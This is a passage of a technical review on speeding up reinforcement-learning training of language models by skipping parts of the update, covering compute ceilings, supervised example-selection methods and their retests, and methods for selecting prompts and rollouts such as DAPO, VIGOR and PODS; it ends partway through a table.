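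A memory shortage can slow the trainer by forcing it to process fewer rollouts at once. Wang and colleagues observed this in OpenRLHF, a training framework that kept several models' weights on the GPUs when it could have moved them elsewhere. Their own system was up to 2.65 times faster than OpenRLHF at generation and up to 3.01 times faster overall. Compared with veRL, the open-source version of HybridFlow, it was up to 2.32 times faster at generation and up to 1.50 times faster overall. OpenRLHF was therefore only slightly slower than veRL at generation but took about twice as long overall. If generation took 68% of veRL's time, roughly 60% of OpenRLHF's time went to other stages.

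Faster generation raises the update's share of step time, even if the update takes as long as before. Kim and colleagues cut generation for their 7-billion-parameter model from 82 seconds to 62, which lowered generation's share of step time from 62% to 56%.

In asynchronous training, the balance between generation and training also depends on how many GPUs each stage has. With enough generators, rollouts arrive faster than the trainer can use them, and training becomes the bottleneck. Olmo 3 used 2.5 generator GPU-hours for each trainer GPU-hour, but rollouts would still have had to arrive about four times faster to keep the trainer busy. Morrison and colleagues add that more generator GPUs would not completely solve the problem, because the longest responses would still cause delays. Generation also limited another asynchronous run, in *R³L* (2026), where GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model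 took 1,148 seconds per step to generate rollouts and 121 seconds to train on them.

### The ceiling on any saving

Suppose that the update takes a share f of a synchronous step and a method avoids a fraction s of that time. The step then takes 1 − fs of its former time, so the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1 - fs}$$

This is Amdahl's law, a standard result about speeding up one part of a computation. It gives an upper limit on the speedup because it leaves out the time spent choosing what to skip and any extra training steps needed to reach the same quality.

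In Cheng and colleagues' runs, f is 0.41 and 0.22 for the arithmetic runs and at most 0.13 for the long 30-billion-parameter run. The 0.13 figure counts all time outside generation as update time.

| Update's share, f | Half the update skipped | 97% skipped | All of it skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1.26 times faster | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| 0.22 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.13 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.15 |

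A method that skips 97% of the update would therefore save at most 40% of the time in the most favourable run and at most 13% in the least favourable. Once a method skips most of the update, skipping more saves very little additional time.

The formula can also be used to check published claims. If skipping updates alone speeds up a run by a factor of S, f must be at least 1 − 1/S. For example, a run can double in speed this way only if updates took at least half of its time.

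The fraction s is a fraction of time, and it can be well below the fraction of rollouts skipped. If a method needs the training forward pass to decide which rollouts to keep, every rollout still goes through that pass. With adapters and full recomputation, as in the 0.41 run, the forward pass is about a third of the update's arithmetic. If time within the update is proportional to arithmetic, skipping the rest of the update for 97% of rollouts gives an s of about 0.65, and the ceiling falls from 1.66 to 1.36. The fixed time for the optimiser step and gradient exchange lowers the ceiling further.

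A method that rejects rollouts earlier can save more than the update time. In the same run, computing log-probabilities took another 28% of the time. Screening on rewards alone could skip that computation too, which would raise f to 0.69 and the ceiling to 3.0.

### Profiling a run

A few dozen ordinary training steps are enough to find f for a particular run:

1. Time generation, reward scoring, log-probability passes, the update and weight transfers separately. Programs usually send work to a GPU and carry on, so make the program wait for the GPU to finish before each clock reading.
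2. Split the update into its forward pass, backward pass, optimiser step and communication. This shows which parts a given method could skip.
3. Repeat the measurement later in training, since response lengths change.
4. Add up the phases and compare the total with the elapsed time for the step. If they agree, the stages run one after another and the formula applies. If the total is clearly larger, some stages overlap.

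Reward scoring needs its own timer because it can be slow for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with language models grading the answers against lists of criteria. Scoring took a substantial share of the time, partly because of delays in calling the grading models over an API. With fixed criteria, 500 steps took 25 hours, while the estimates for two methods that revised the criteria during training were 51 and 60 hours. Counting everything outside generation as update time would badly overestimate f in such a run.

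When generation and training overlap on separate GPUs, the slower of the two sets the pace. If generation takes G seconds per step and the update takes U, the speed-up from skipping a fraction s of the update is approximately

$$\frac{\max(G, U)}{\max(G,\ U(1-s))}$$

When generation and the update run at the same time, shortening the update doesn't speed up the run if generation takes longer, as it did for Olmo 3. If the update takes 100 seconds and generation takes 60, skipping 40% of the update makes the run 1.67 times faster. Skipping more doesn't help, because generation still takes 60 seconds.

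The trainer's idle time shows which case applies. Low power draw is a quick sign of idling. Olmo 3's trainer GPUs averaged 130–220 watts, compared with about 600 for the generators. Rollout age is another clue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the policy updates that occur while a rollout is being generated from those that occur while it waits for the trainer. Long waits suggest that the trainer can't keep up, though a finished rollout may also be waiting for the rest of its group.

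Skipping updates in a generation-limited run can still free trainer GPUs for generation, but rebalancing work among the GPUs may provide much of that gain without skipping anything. Olmo 3 used 95,900 GPU-hours, but the generators' 68,500 GPU-hours and the trainer's 6,900 busy GPU-hours total only about 75,400. If the work could be divided perfectly among the GPUs, rebalancing alone would make the run up to 1.27 times faster. Also skipping 97% of the update would make it only another 1.10 times faster.

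## Scoring examples before back-propagating: the method and its record in supervised learning

Screening is one way to skip part of the update. It gives each training example a score that takes little compute to calculate, then runs the backward pass only on the examples that score well. Researchers developed it mainly in supervised learning, where every example comes with a correct answer, and mostly on image classifiers. The early papers reported large speed-ups, but a later test that gave every method the same training time found no gain from screening in language-model training.

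### What a screening pass costs

The usual score in supervised learning is the loss, which takes a forward pass to compute. If a forward pass over one example takes 1 unit of compute and a backward pass takes 2, ordinary training takes 3 units per example. If screening runs its own forward pass over every example, and a fraction k of them then goes through normal training, the average is 1 + 3k units per example. This is below 3 only if k is below two thirds. Keeping three quarters of the examples would take 8% more compute than training on all of them without screening.

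The threshold depends on how expensive the backward pass is. If it costs r forward passes, a separate screening pass saves compute when

$$k < \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The threshold rises to three quarters with full recomputation, where r is 3, and falls to one half with low-rank adapters, where r is about 1.

A trainer can also keep the activations from the screening pass and run the backward pass directly on the chosen examples. The compute is then 1 + 2k, which is always below 3, but the GPU must hold every candidate's activations until the trainer has chosen.

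Reinforcement learning has an advantage here, because generation and scoring have already produced the log-probabilities and the reward. A score built from these numbers, such as Osband's delight, needs no further pass through a model, so the update costs only 3k. In *BOTS* (2025), which chooses tasks for reinforcement learning of language models, the choosing took 0.2% of the running time or less. (If PPO goes over a batch several times, the log-probabilities are out of date after the first update, though the rewards remain valid.)

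| Kept fraction | Separate screening pass | Activations reused | Score already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 108% | 83% | 75% |
| 50% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 25% | 58% | 50% | 25% |
| 3% | 36% | 35% | 3% |

The percentages show compute per candidate example relative to ordinary training. The first two methods run a forward pass on every candidate, so their percentages cannot fall below one third. The last column has no such minimum, but it covers only the update, not generation.

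These figures favor screening, because they assume that the discarded examples would have taught the model nothing. Comparing compute per update is a stricter test. Filling a batch with kept examples means screening 1/k candidates for each one, so if screening uses a separate forward pass, an update takes 1 + 1/(3k) times as much compute as an ordinary update of the same size. That is 1.67 times as much when half the examples are kept and 4.33 times when a tenth are. Screening saves compute only if it reduces the number of updates needed to reach the target by more than that factor.

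### Choosing examples by their loss

Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, introduced Selective-Backprop, which trains mostly on examples with high loss. An example that the network already classifies well has a low loss and usually a small gradient, so skipping it should change the update little. The method ranks each new loss among the most recent ones and selects the example with probability

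$$P = (\text{percentile of the loss})^{\beta}$$

An example at the 90th percentile has a 90% chance of selection when β is 1 and an 81% chance when β is 2. At the 10th percentile, the chances are 10% and 1%. On average, the method keeps 1/(β + 1) of the examples, which is one half when β is 1 and one third when β is 2. The trainer collects selected examples until they fill a batch, then trains on it.

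Jiang and colleagues measured how long training took to come within 10%, 20% or 40% of the ordinary run's final error. Selective-Backprop was 1.2 to 1.5 times faster on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, about 1.2 times faster on the harder CIFAR-100, and 3.4 to 3.5 times faster on SVHN, a set of some 600,000 photographed digits. The SVHN runs kept about a quarter of the examples. By the count above, that allows a speed-up of only 1.7 for the same number of examples screened, so the rest must have come from needing fewer passes over the data. Reusing each loss for three passes cut the time by a further 26% on average.

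Keeping fewer examples sped up early learning but could raise the final error, and ordinary training did better with the longest time budgets. Wrong labels were another problem, since they produce a high loss however good the model is. With 20% of the labels scrambled, the network learned the wrong answers and ended with a higher error. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) also found that methods favouring high loss do worse on noisy data.

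### Estimating the gradient and correcting for the choice

A year earlier, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, used importance sampling, which corrects for the uneven choice of examples. The trainer draws example i from B candidates with probability $g_i$ and multiplies its gradient by $1/(Bg_i)$. An example drawn four times as often as under uniform sampling therefore counts a quarter as much each time. The average gradient is the same as in ordinary training, and only its noise changes.

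The noise is lowest when each example's probability of being drawn is proportional to the size of its gradient, but finding that size exactly would take the backward pass that the method is meant to avoid. Katharopoulos and Fleuret proved an upper bound that needs only the forward pass. The bound is the size of the loss gradient at the network's final outputs, times a constant that is the same for all examples. For a standard classifier, this gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). With two classes, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.9 has an output gradient of size 0.14. At 0.5 the size is 0.71, so the trainer draws that example five times as often. In their tests, the bound followed the true gradient size far more closely than the loss did.

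Their condition for a saving uses the same costs as the break-even formula. Screening B candidates and training on b of them costs B + 3b. If the better choice reduces noise as much as a batch τ times larger would, screening is sure to pay when

$$B + 3b < 3\tau b$$

For 640 candidates and a batch of 128, τ must exceed 2.67. The software estimates τ during training and samples at random until τ passes the threshold. A lower threshold of 1.5 also worked on CIFAR.

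The experiments compared runs of equal elapsed time, and on CIFAR the learning-rate schedule also depended on elapsed time. Test error fell from 8.7% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 34% to 32% on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on photographs of indoor scenes for half an hour gave an error of 28.1%, compared with 33.7% for random sampling. These gains are more modest than a 3.5-fold speed-up, but the comparison is fairer. Jiang and colleagues reported that Selective-Backprop was up to 1.8 times faster than importance sampling. However, the version of importance sampling they ran scored examples by loss rather than by the gradient bound, and it left out the corrective reweighting.

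In *K-ABENA* (2026), a small study of selective backpropagation, the reweighting correction raised accuracy from 39% to 81% with 40% label noise, at the same compute.

### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tried to separate useful hard examples from hopeless ones. Their score, RHO-LOSS, is

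$$L_{\text{current model}} - L_{\text{holdout model}}$$

where the holdout model is a small one trained beforehand on separate data. Its loss estimates how much error would remain without training on the example itself, which they call the irreducible loss. An example that the current model has already learned has a low first term. A mislabelled example has a high second term, because other data can't predict a wrong label. What scores well is an example that other data would help to predict but that the current model still gets wrong.

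RHO-LOSS trained on the highest-scoring tenth of each large batch. On Clothing-1M, a dataset of a million clothing images with unreliable labels from the web, it needed 18 times fewer steps than random selection, averaged over several architectures, and its final accuracy was 2 points higher. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels corrupted, selecting by training loss alone reached a final accuracy of 28%, compared with 85% for random selection and 91% for RHO-LOSS.

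The saving in compute was much smaller than the saving in steps. Since each update takes 4.33 times as much compute, 18 times fewer steps would cut compute roughly fourfold, and Mindermann and colleagues report 2.7 times fewer FLOPs once they include training the holdout model. On clean CIFAR-100, RHO-LOSS reached 52.5% accuracy in 77 epochs instead of 133. If an epoch there means a fixed number of updates, as the Clothing-1M figures imply, that run used more compute than ordinary training. Mindermann and colleagues say they designed their implementation to save time, not compute. They suggest that extra machines could do the screening in parallel, but did not test this.

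### Prioritised experience replay

Reinforcement learning has an older form of prioritisation that saves compute in a different way. Agents that learn to play Atari games often store past moves and train on each one several times. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) stored each move with its latest prediction error, the gap between the value the agent had expected and a new estimate based on what happened next. They trained more often on moves with large errors and used importance weights to correct for this uneven sampling, partly at first and fully by the end of training.

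There is no screening pass, because the stored error comes from the last time the agent trained on that move, and every move drawn gets a normal update. The saving comes from needing fewer updates, as the agents matched the baseline's performance after 38–47% of the training time. But the stored errors can be badly out of date, and a move with a small error at first may never be drawn again. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applied the idea behind RHO-LOSS to replay. Both methods are less useful for PPO and GRPO, because they discard each batch after one or a few updates.

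### The retest with equal budgets

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested Selective-Backprop and RHO-LOSS on language-model pretraining. They were concerned about how earlier papers had measured speed-ups. Training normally lowers the learning rate, the size of each weight change, towards zero, and a model tends to perform best only at the end of that schedule. Suppose that two runs follow the same schedule by number of steps and the screened run finishes first. A comparison at that moment catches the ordinary run with its learning rate still high, when a shorter schedule might have brought it to the same result in the same time. Kaddour and colleagues found this flaw in several papers, including the one on Selective-Backprop. (Jiang and colleagues had tried a constant and a faster schedule, with similar results, but had not fitted the schedule to each time budget.)

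In the retest, Kaddour and colleagues used each method to train a BERT-style model of 120 million parameters for 6, 12 or 24 hours on one GPU, with the learning rate reaching its minimum exactly when the time ran out. To make different machines comparable, they calculated training time as the number of steps multiplied by the time per step on a reference GPU. They tuned each method's settings and did not count the time spent training RHO-LOSS's holdout model. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and the loss on unseen web text.

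| Method | GLUE, 6 hours | GLUE, 12 hours | GLUE, 24 hours | Validation loss, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 2.10 |
| Selective-Backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 2.18 |
| RHO-LOSS | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 2.16 |

The differences in 24-hour GLUE scores are within the variation between runs, but the validation losses are clearly worse than with ordinary training. Neither method beat ordinary training on validation loss on two other text collections.

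Kaddour and colleagues then ignored the time spent on selection and gave the screened runs as many updates as a 12-hour ordinary run. Selective-Backprop took about 1.7 times as long as ordinary training, as the per-update formula predicts when half the examples are kept. RHO-LOSS, which kept a tenth, took 5.3 times as long, compared with a predicted 4.33. Even with the extra time, Selective-Backprop scored 77.9 on GLUE, against 77.8 for ordinary training, and RHO-LOSS scored 77.2 despite a slightly lower validation loss.

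This last experiment is the most relevant to RLHF, where scoring does add almost no compute. It suggests that the model learned no more from the chosen examples than from random ones, so neither method would have helped even if scoring had taken no compute. The result may not transfer completely, because the models were small and the main runs used each text at most once, which left fewer already-learned examples to skip than in many passes over an image dataset. Policy-gradient training also produces rollouts with zero advantage, which are safe to skip.

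### Later tests

Newer work has mostly found smaller savings, under narrower conditions. In *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023) trained large image models at Google DeepMind, keeping half of the candidate examples. Choosing high-loss examples barely helped. Choosing them with scores in the style of RHO-LOSS made learning 33% faster, but the scoring used more compute than the faster learning saved. Replacing both scoring models with much smaller ones produced a net saving of up to 25% of total compute.

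In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) fine-tuned language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in more than 600 training runs, and counted the compute each data selection method used before training began. Methods that scored examples with a language model's loss or gradients were almost never the best use of compute, and simple word matching usually did better. Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model must be about five times larger than the scoring model for loss-based selection to be worth its compute, and about ten times larger for gradient-based selection. An exception is when many training runs reuse the same scores, because the compute used for scoring is then spread across those runs.

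*CAPSkip* (Choi, 2026), the newest retest, adds a new rule for choosing which examples to skip. Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel, so a group of examples can have a small combined gradient even when their individual gradients are large. CAPSkip therefore skips correctly classified examples as long as their combined gradient in the final layer is no more than 9% as large as the whole batch's. When Choi fine-tuned a pretrained image model on CIFAR-100, 35% of the examples got a backward pass, and training took 57.6% of the usual time, close to the 57% that (1 + 2k)/3 predicts. Accuracy was 87.25%, against 87.00% for an ordinary run of about the same duration. Selective-Backprop, given the same efficient implementation, ended 0.39 points below ordinary training at equal time. These are averages of only three runs, and the new rule showed no clear advantage when Choi trained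 a different network from scratch.

Choi also tested setting the skipped examples' loss to zero, with the backward pass still running over the whole batch. In the from-scratch runs, which kept about 74% of examples, this took about 98% of the ordinary training time, compared with 92% when the skipped examples were left out of the backward pass.

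## Choosing which prompts and which responses to train on

Some rollouts in policy-gradient training have an advantage of exactly zero, and these can be identified before the update starts. Skipping them loses almost no training signal. Several methods therefore drop whole prompts, either before or after the policy generates responses to them. Others train on only a few of the responses to each prompt, which can save more compute but also discards some useful rollouts.

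### When every response earns the same reward

GRPO measures each rollout against the average of its group. If all K rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the backward pass does its usual work only to multiply the result by zero. When the reward is simply right or wrong and the policy solves the prompt with probability p, the chance of this is

$$p^K + (1-p)^K$$

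With eight rollouts, the chance of a uniform group is 0.8% for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 43% for one that it solves nine times in ten (or one time in ten). At p = 0.99 it is 92%. Larger groups reduce this chance. With 64 rollouts and p = 0.9, only about one group in 850 is uniform. The waste tends to grow as the policy improves. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DAPO* that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept rising during training.

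In a pipeline with a policy and a checker, the update takes 6N of the 8N operations per token, so dropping 43% of the groups after scoring saves about 32% of the compute. The gradient stays the same as long as the trainer still divides the loss by the original number of rollouts. However, if the loss includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, as GRPO's originally did, dropping a uniform group changes the gradient because the group still contributes the gradient of that penalty.

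RLHF with a learned reward model rarely offers this free saving. The scores are graded, so exact ties are uncommon, and in PPO the advantages come from a critic and needn't be zero even when the rewards are equal. A trainer could still drop prompts whose scores barely differ. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from such prompts. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

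$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is over the responses that the initial policy gives to each training prompt. This holds even for a perfectly accurate reward model, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses and variance depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose that a policy gives two responses equally often. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 rank them as well as scores of 0 and 1 do, but the variance is 10,000 times smaller and the lower bound on training time about 22 times higher. Experiments on standard RLHF datasets with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some of them, a reward model with a higher variance even trained a better policy than the true reward did.

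The proof assumes exact gradients. GRPO adds a further complication because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages, −1 and 1, as scores of 0 and 1. A screen for low-signal prompts in RLHF would therefore have to use the spread of the scores before this division.

### Refilling the batch, or predicting which prompts to skip

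Dropping uniform groups leaves a smaller batch, which makes the gradient noisier. In DAPO, Yu and colleagues address this with dynamic sampling. The trainer discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and the policy answers more prompts until the batch is full. If 43% of groups are uniform, the policy must generate 1.75 times as many groups to fill a batch. Such an update takes about 19% more operations than an ordinary one but contains 75% more rollouts with a signal. DAPO therefore saves backward passes only indirectly, by reaching a given accuracy in fewer updates.

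In Yu and colleagues' run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 16 responses per prompt, plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and then adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. With dynamic sampling, the run reached the same performance sooner, despite the extra generation. Yu and colleagues explain that a few very long responses determine how long generation takes in a synchronous system, so additional prompts add little time. This argument works best if the policy generates the extra responses alongside the others. In their algorithm, though, a shortfall triggers another round of sampling, and training must wait for the slowest response in that round too.

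*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight used more compute without improving accuracy. It suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. DAPO's rule can't do that, because it keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the experiment may have tested a different filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the stronger objection that a fixed group size discards hard prompts almost automatically. If the policy solves a prompt once in 50 attempts on average, all the responses in a group of 16 will fail 72% of the time. DAPO then discards the group, although a few dozen more attempts would probably have produced a success. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of samples per prompt.

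A trainer can also try to avoid generating groups that give no training signal. GRESO, introduced by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Act Only When It Pays*, uses each prompt's past rewards to predict whether it will be uninformative, and if so skips it before generation. This works because prompts that gave no signal in one pass over the data tend to give none in the next. Skipping a prompt saves both generation and the update. DAPO already keeps such groups out of the update, so GRESO's saving over DAPO is in generation.

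GRESO needs a full pass over the data to build up its record, which weakened it in a later comparison where training lasted only one or two passes. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, trained four models and averaged each model's scores on six mathematics benchmarks. With the same number of rollouts as plain GRPO, GRESO scored lower on three models and 0.1 points higher on the fourth. With the same number of updates, which took about twice as many rollouts, it scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher on all four.

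Jiang and colleagues tested their own method, VIGOR, which needs no history. The policy answers every prompt twice. The half of the prompts with the most varied rewards get four more attempts, the top half of those get eight more, and the final eighth of all prompts get another 16. Each prompt therefore gets between two and 30 rollouts, and the average is still eight. On a 3-billion-parameter model, VIGOR reached the target score in 50 updates, compared with 105 for GRESO, and was 2.65 times faster in wall-clock time. The gain comes from better use of generation, and the number of rollouts in each update stays the same.

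### How much of DASH's saving comes from the filter

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* that their method, DASH, cuts training time by 83% compared with a standard implementation of GRPO. DASH uses gradient filtering, which drops rollouts whose advantage has an absolute value below 0.1. It also generates responses in large batches and then trains on them in small ones, because generation needs much less memory per response than training does. The standard implementation generated responses in small batches to match what the GPUs could train on.

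Because Huang and colleagues also ran DASH without the filter, it is possible to separate the two effects:

| Training run, 0.5-billion-parameter model | Standard GRPO | Large sampling batches | Large batches and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, time | 38.9 hours | 6.9 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Mathematics, accuracy on MATH | 27.6% | 27.4% | 27.2% |
| Coding, time | 35.3 minutes | 16.3 minutes | 16.5 minutes |
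| Coding, solved at first attempt | 11.4% | 10.5% | 11.4% |

On mathematics, larger sampling batches saved 32 hours and the filter saved 18 minutes, about 1% of the total saving. On coding, the filter saved no time. When the GPUs trained on four responses at a time instead of two, the filter cut the time by 10%, from 5.1 hours to 4.6, but accuracy on MATH fell from 31.8% to 28.4%. That drop could be due to chance, since the comparison used 500 test problems and one run of each kind.

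The threshold of 0.1 is also less selective than it looks. Huang and colleagues drew four responses per prompt and did not divide by the standard deviation. With a right-or-wrong reward, the smallest nonzero advantage is then 0.25, so the filter would remove only groups in which every response got the same reward. They report no loss of accuracy from this on the main run, as one would expect, but that result is little evidence about the effect of dropping rollouts with small nonzero advantages.

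It is less clear why removing these groups saved so little time. One likely reason is that GPUs training together have to wait for the slowest one. If the uniform groups fall unevenly across the GPUs, a GPU that still has a full load delays the rest.

### Ranking prompts by how much they can teach

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning-Zone Energy*, go beyond uniform groups and rank all the prompts in a batch. After the policy has generated eight responses to each, the trainer computes

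$$E = (1 - p_0)\cdot 4p(1-p)\cdot(1 + 0.3\,m)$$

Here p is the current share of correct responses, $p_0$ is the share at the start of training, and m is the difference between p and its recent average. The first factor is larger for prompts that were hard at the start. The middle factor is 1 when the policy gets half the responses right and 0 when the group's responses are all right or all wrong. The last factor is larger for prompts on which the policy is improving. A prompt that started at 25%, has recently averaged 40% and is now at 50% scores 0.77, while one that has stayed at 75% scores 0.19. The trainer adds random noise to the scores and updates on the top 40% of groups.

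With this rule, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its full-data baseline after 2.40 hours, 40% less than the 3.97 hours the baseline took to level off. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the times were 3.51 and 4.92 hours, a 29% reduction. Cui and colleagues estimate that training takes 36% fewer FLOPs, which matches the 10N budget because skipping a 6N update for 60% of the rollouts removes 3.6N. The rule saves compute only in the update, since the policy must still generate responses to every prompt for the trainer to compute p. A separate rule reduces generation by setting aside prompts that the policy has solved completely in two successive passes, and retesting some of them later in case the policy can no longer solve them. Adding this rule raised the speed-up from 1.65 to 1.80 for the smaller model and from 1.40 to 1.91 for the larger one, with a small loss of accuracy.

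Accuracy also rose, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the speedup. On three harder tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.9%, compared with 32.6% when trained on all the data and 31.5% when trained on a random 40% of the prompts. The corresponding averages for the 7-billion-parameter model were 50.0%, 47.5% and 46.7%. These are each run's best scores at any point in training, and some of the tests are very small. The largest relative gain Cui and colleagues report is 45.9% on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The score there rose from 12.2% to 17.8%, which amounts to fewer than two more problems solved.

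The paper calls the added noise small but specifies a distribution with a standard deviation of 1.28, which is about as large as the whole range of possible scores. With that much noise, a uniform group with a score of zero would outrank the prompt that scored 0.77 about a third of the time. Either the code uses less noise than the paper specifies, or much of the selection was random.

The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, dropping uniform groups for the current update only. Cui and colleagues did test Reinforce-Rej, which they describe as permanently removing a prompt the first time its group is uniform. It averaged 29.4% and 42.5%, well below training on everything. This result is consistent with the argument that uniform groups are safe to skip, because permanent removal also discards prompts that the policy fails now but may solve after a few hundred more updates.

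| Method | Effect on generation | Effect on the update stage |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping uniform groups | None | Smaller updates |
| DAPO | More per update | Same size, but fewer updates needed |
| GRESO | Less, after the first pass over the data | Fewer useless groups |
| VIGOR | Same amount, moved to promising prompts | Same size, but fewer updates needed |
| DASH, large sampling batches | Much faster | Little change |
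| DASH, gradient filter | None | 0–10% off the whole run |
| Learning-Zone Energy, ranking | None | 60% of groups skipped |
| Learning-Zone Energy, setting solved prompts aside | Less | Fewer useless groups |

### Training on a few responses from each group

The other approach keeps the prompt and discards some of its responses. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) introduces the most thoroughly tested version, PODS (policy optimisation with down-sampling).

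PODS generates n rollouts for each prompt and trains on only m of them. It was motivated by measurements from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with eight A100 GPUs. Increasing the number of rollouts per GPU from 8 to 512 cut the generation time per token by a factor of 21, but the update ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per GPU. The usual solution is gradient accumulation, in which each GPU processes the rollouts in several smaller batches and adds up the gradients before the optimiser step, but this makes the update much slower.

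The max-variance rule keeps the m rollouts whose rewards have the largest variance. Checking every subset is impractical, since there are nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16 rollouts from 64. Xu and colleagues proved that the best subset always consists of some number of the highest rewards and some number of the lowest. Any other subset must contain a reward at or below the subset's average while a rollout with an equal or lower reward is left out (or the same thing above the average). Swapping the two can't move the reward closer to the average, so the variance can't fall. Repeating such swaps leads to a subset made up only of the highest and lowest rewards. The trainer therefore sorts the rewards and tries each split between top and bottom, which takes negligible time.

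With right-or-wrong rewards, the rule simplifies to keeping m/2 correct and m/2 incorrect responses. If there are too few of one kind, the trainer keeps all of those and fills the remaining places with the other kind. For example, if 3 of 64 rollouts are correct and m = 16, the trainer keeps those 3 and 13 of the incorrect ones.

PODS then recomputes the advantages from the mean and standard deviation of the chosen rollouts alone, so they still add up to zero. In a direct test, this gave better results than keeping the full group's advantages.

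Xu and colleagues compared PODS with plain GRPO in six settings. The speed-up is the ratio of the times the two methods took to reach 99% of plain GRPO's best accuracy.

| Task | Model | GPUs | Weights trained | PODS: generated, trained on | GRPO: generated and trained on | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 3B | 1 L40S | Adapters | 64, 16 | 16 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B | 1 L40S | Adapters | 64, 16 | 8 | 3.0 |
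| MATH | Qwen2.5 3B | 1 L40S | Adapters | 32, 8 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Chemistry questions | Qwen2.5 3B | 1 L40S | Adapters | 64, 16 | 16 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 3B | 8 H100 | All | 512, 128 | 512 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 8 A100 | All | 512, 128 | 512 | 1.7 |

PODS was at least 1.7 times faster in every setting, but only the last two rows measure the effect of skipping backward passes. In those rows, both methods generated 512 rollouts and PODS trained on a quarter of them. In the single-GPU settings, plain GRPO generated far fewer rollouts, so PODS did extra generation and, except on MATH, at least as much training per update. The single-GPU rows show that choosing 16 rollouts from 64 works better than taking the first 16 generated. The largest speed-up, 3.0 times, comes from the row in which the baseline trained on half as many rollouts as PODS.

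The share of time spent on updates limits any speedup, which gives a rough check on the last two rows. Skipping three quarters of the update makes a run 1.7 times faster only if updates took about 55% of the original run time, unless the run also needed fewer updates. That share is plausible for short arithmetic answers with slow gradient accumulation, but long reasoning runs spend far less of their time on updates.

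In the first setting, performance improved as n rose to about 64 and got worse beyond 128, because generation took longer and the extra responses added little variety. The value of m mattered less until it fell to four or below. Xu and colleagues recommend generating two to four times as many responses as the update uses, or up to 16 times as many if memory is very limited.

The PODS paper states several limits that matter for RLHF. All three tasks had answers that a program could check, and open-ended dialogue may behave differently. The experiments used only GRPO, and the paper makes no claim about PPO. PODS also makes training somewhat off-policy, because the rollouts in the update are no longer a fair sample of what the policy produces. For tasks that need a wide range of prompts, using more prompts with fewer responses each might bring a similar gain.

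In a later comparison by Jiang and colleagues, with 32 rollouts per prompt, PODS needed 5.34 times as many rollouts as VIGOR and took 3.97 times as long to reach the same score. Plain GRPO needed 2.77 times as many rollouts as VIGOR. If the target was the same in both comparisons, PODS used nearly twice as many rollouts as plain GRPO. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the result is consistent with how PODS works. It generates many responses and discards most of them, which makes sense only while generation takes little compute.

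Xu and colleagues justify the max-variance rule partly by citing a theorem from Razin and colleagues. The theorem concerns the variance of the rewards that a policy naturally earns on a prompt. Picking the highest- and lowest-reward responses from a group raises the variance of the sample without changing that underlying variance, so the theorem is a better argument for choosing prompts than for choosing among the responses to one prompt.

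### Completion pruning

*CPPO* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the k responses in each group whose advantages have the largest absolute value. It computes the advantages from the full group and doesn't recompute them after pruning. Since the advantages depend only on the rewards, the trainer can prune before it runs the policy or the reference model over the finished text, which saves those forward passes as well as the backward pass for the dropped responses. Every GPU keeps the same number of responses per question, so none has to wait for another with more work.

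With groups of 16, Lin and colleagues report these results for one pass over the training data:

| Responses kept | GSM8K, 1.5B model: accuracy | Speed-up | MATH, 7B model: accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (plain GRPO) | 77.1% | 1.00 | 75.2% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 77.7% | 1.81 | 75.2% | 1.65 |
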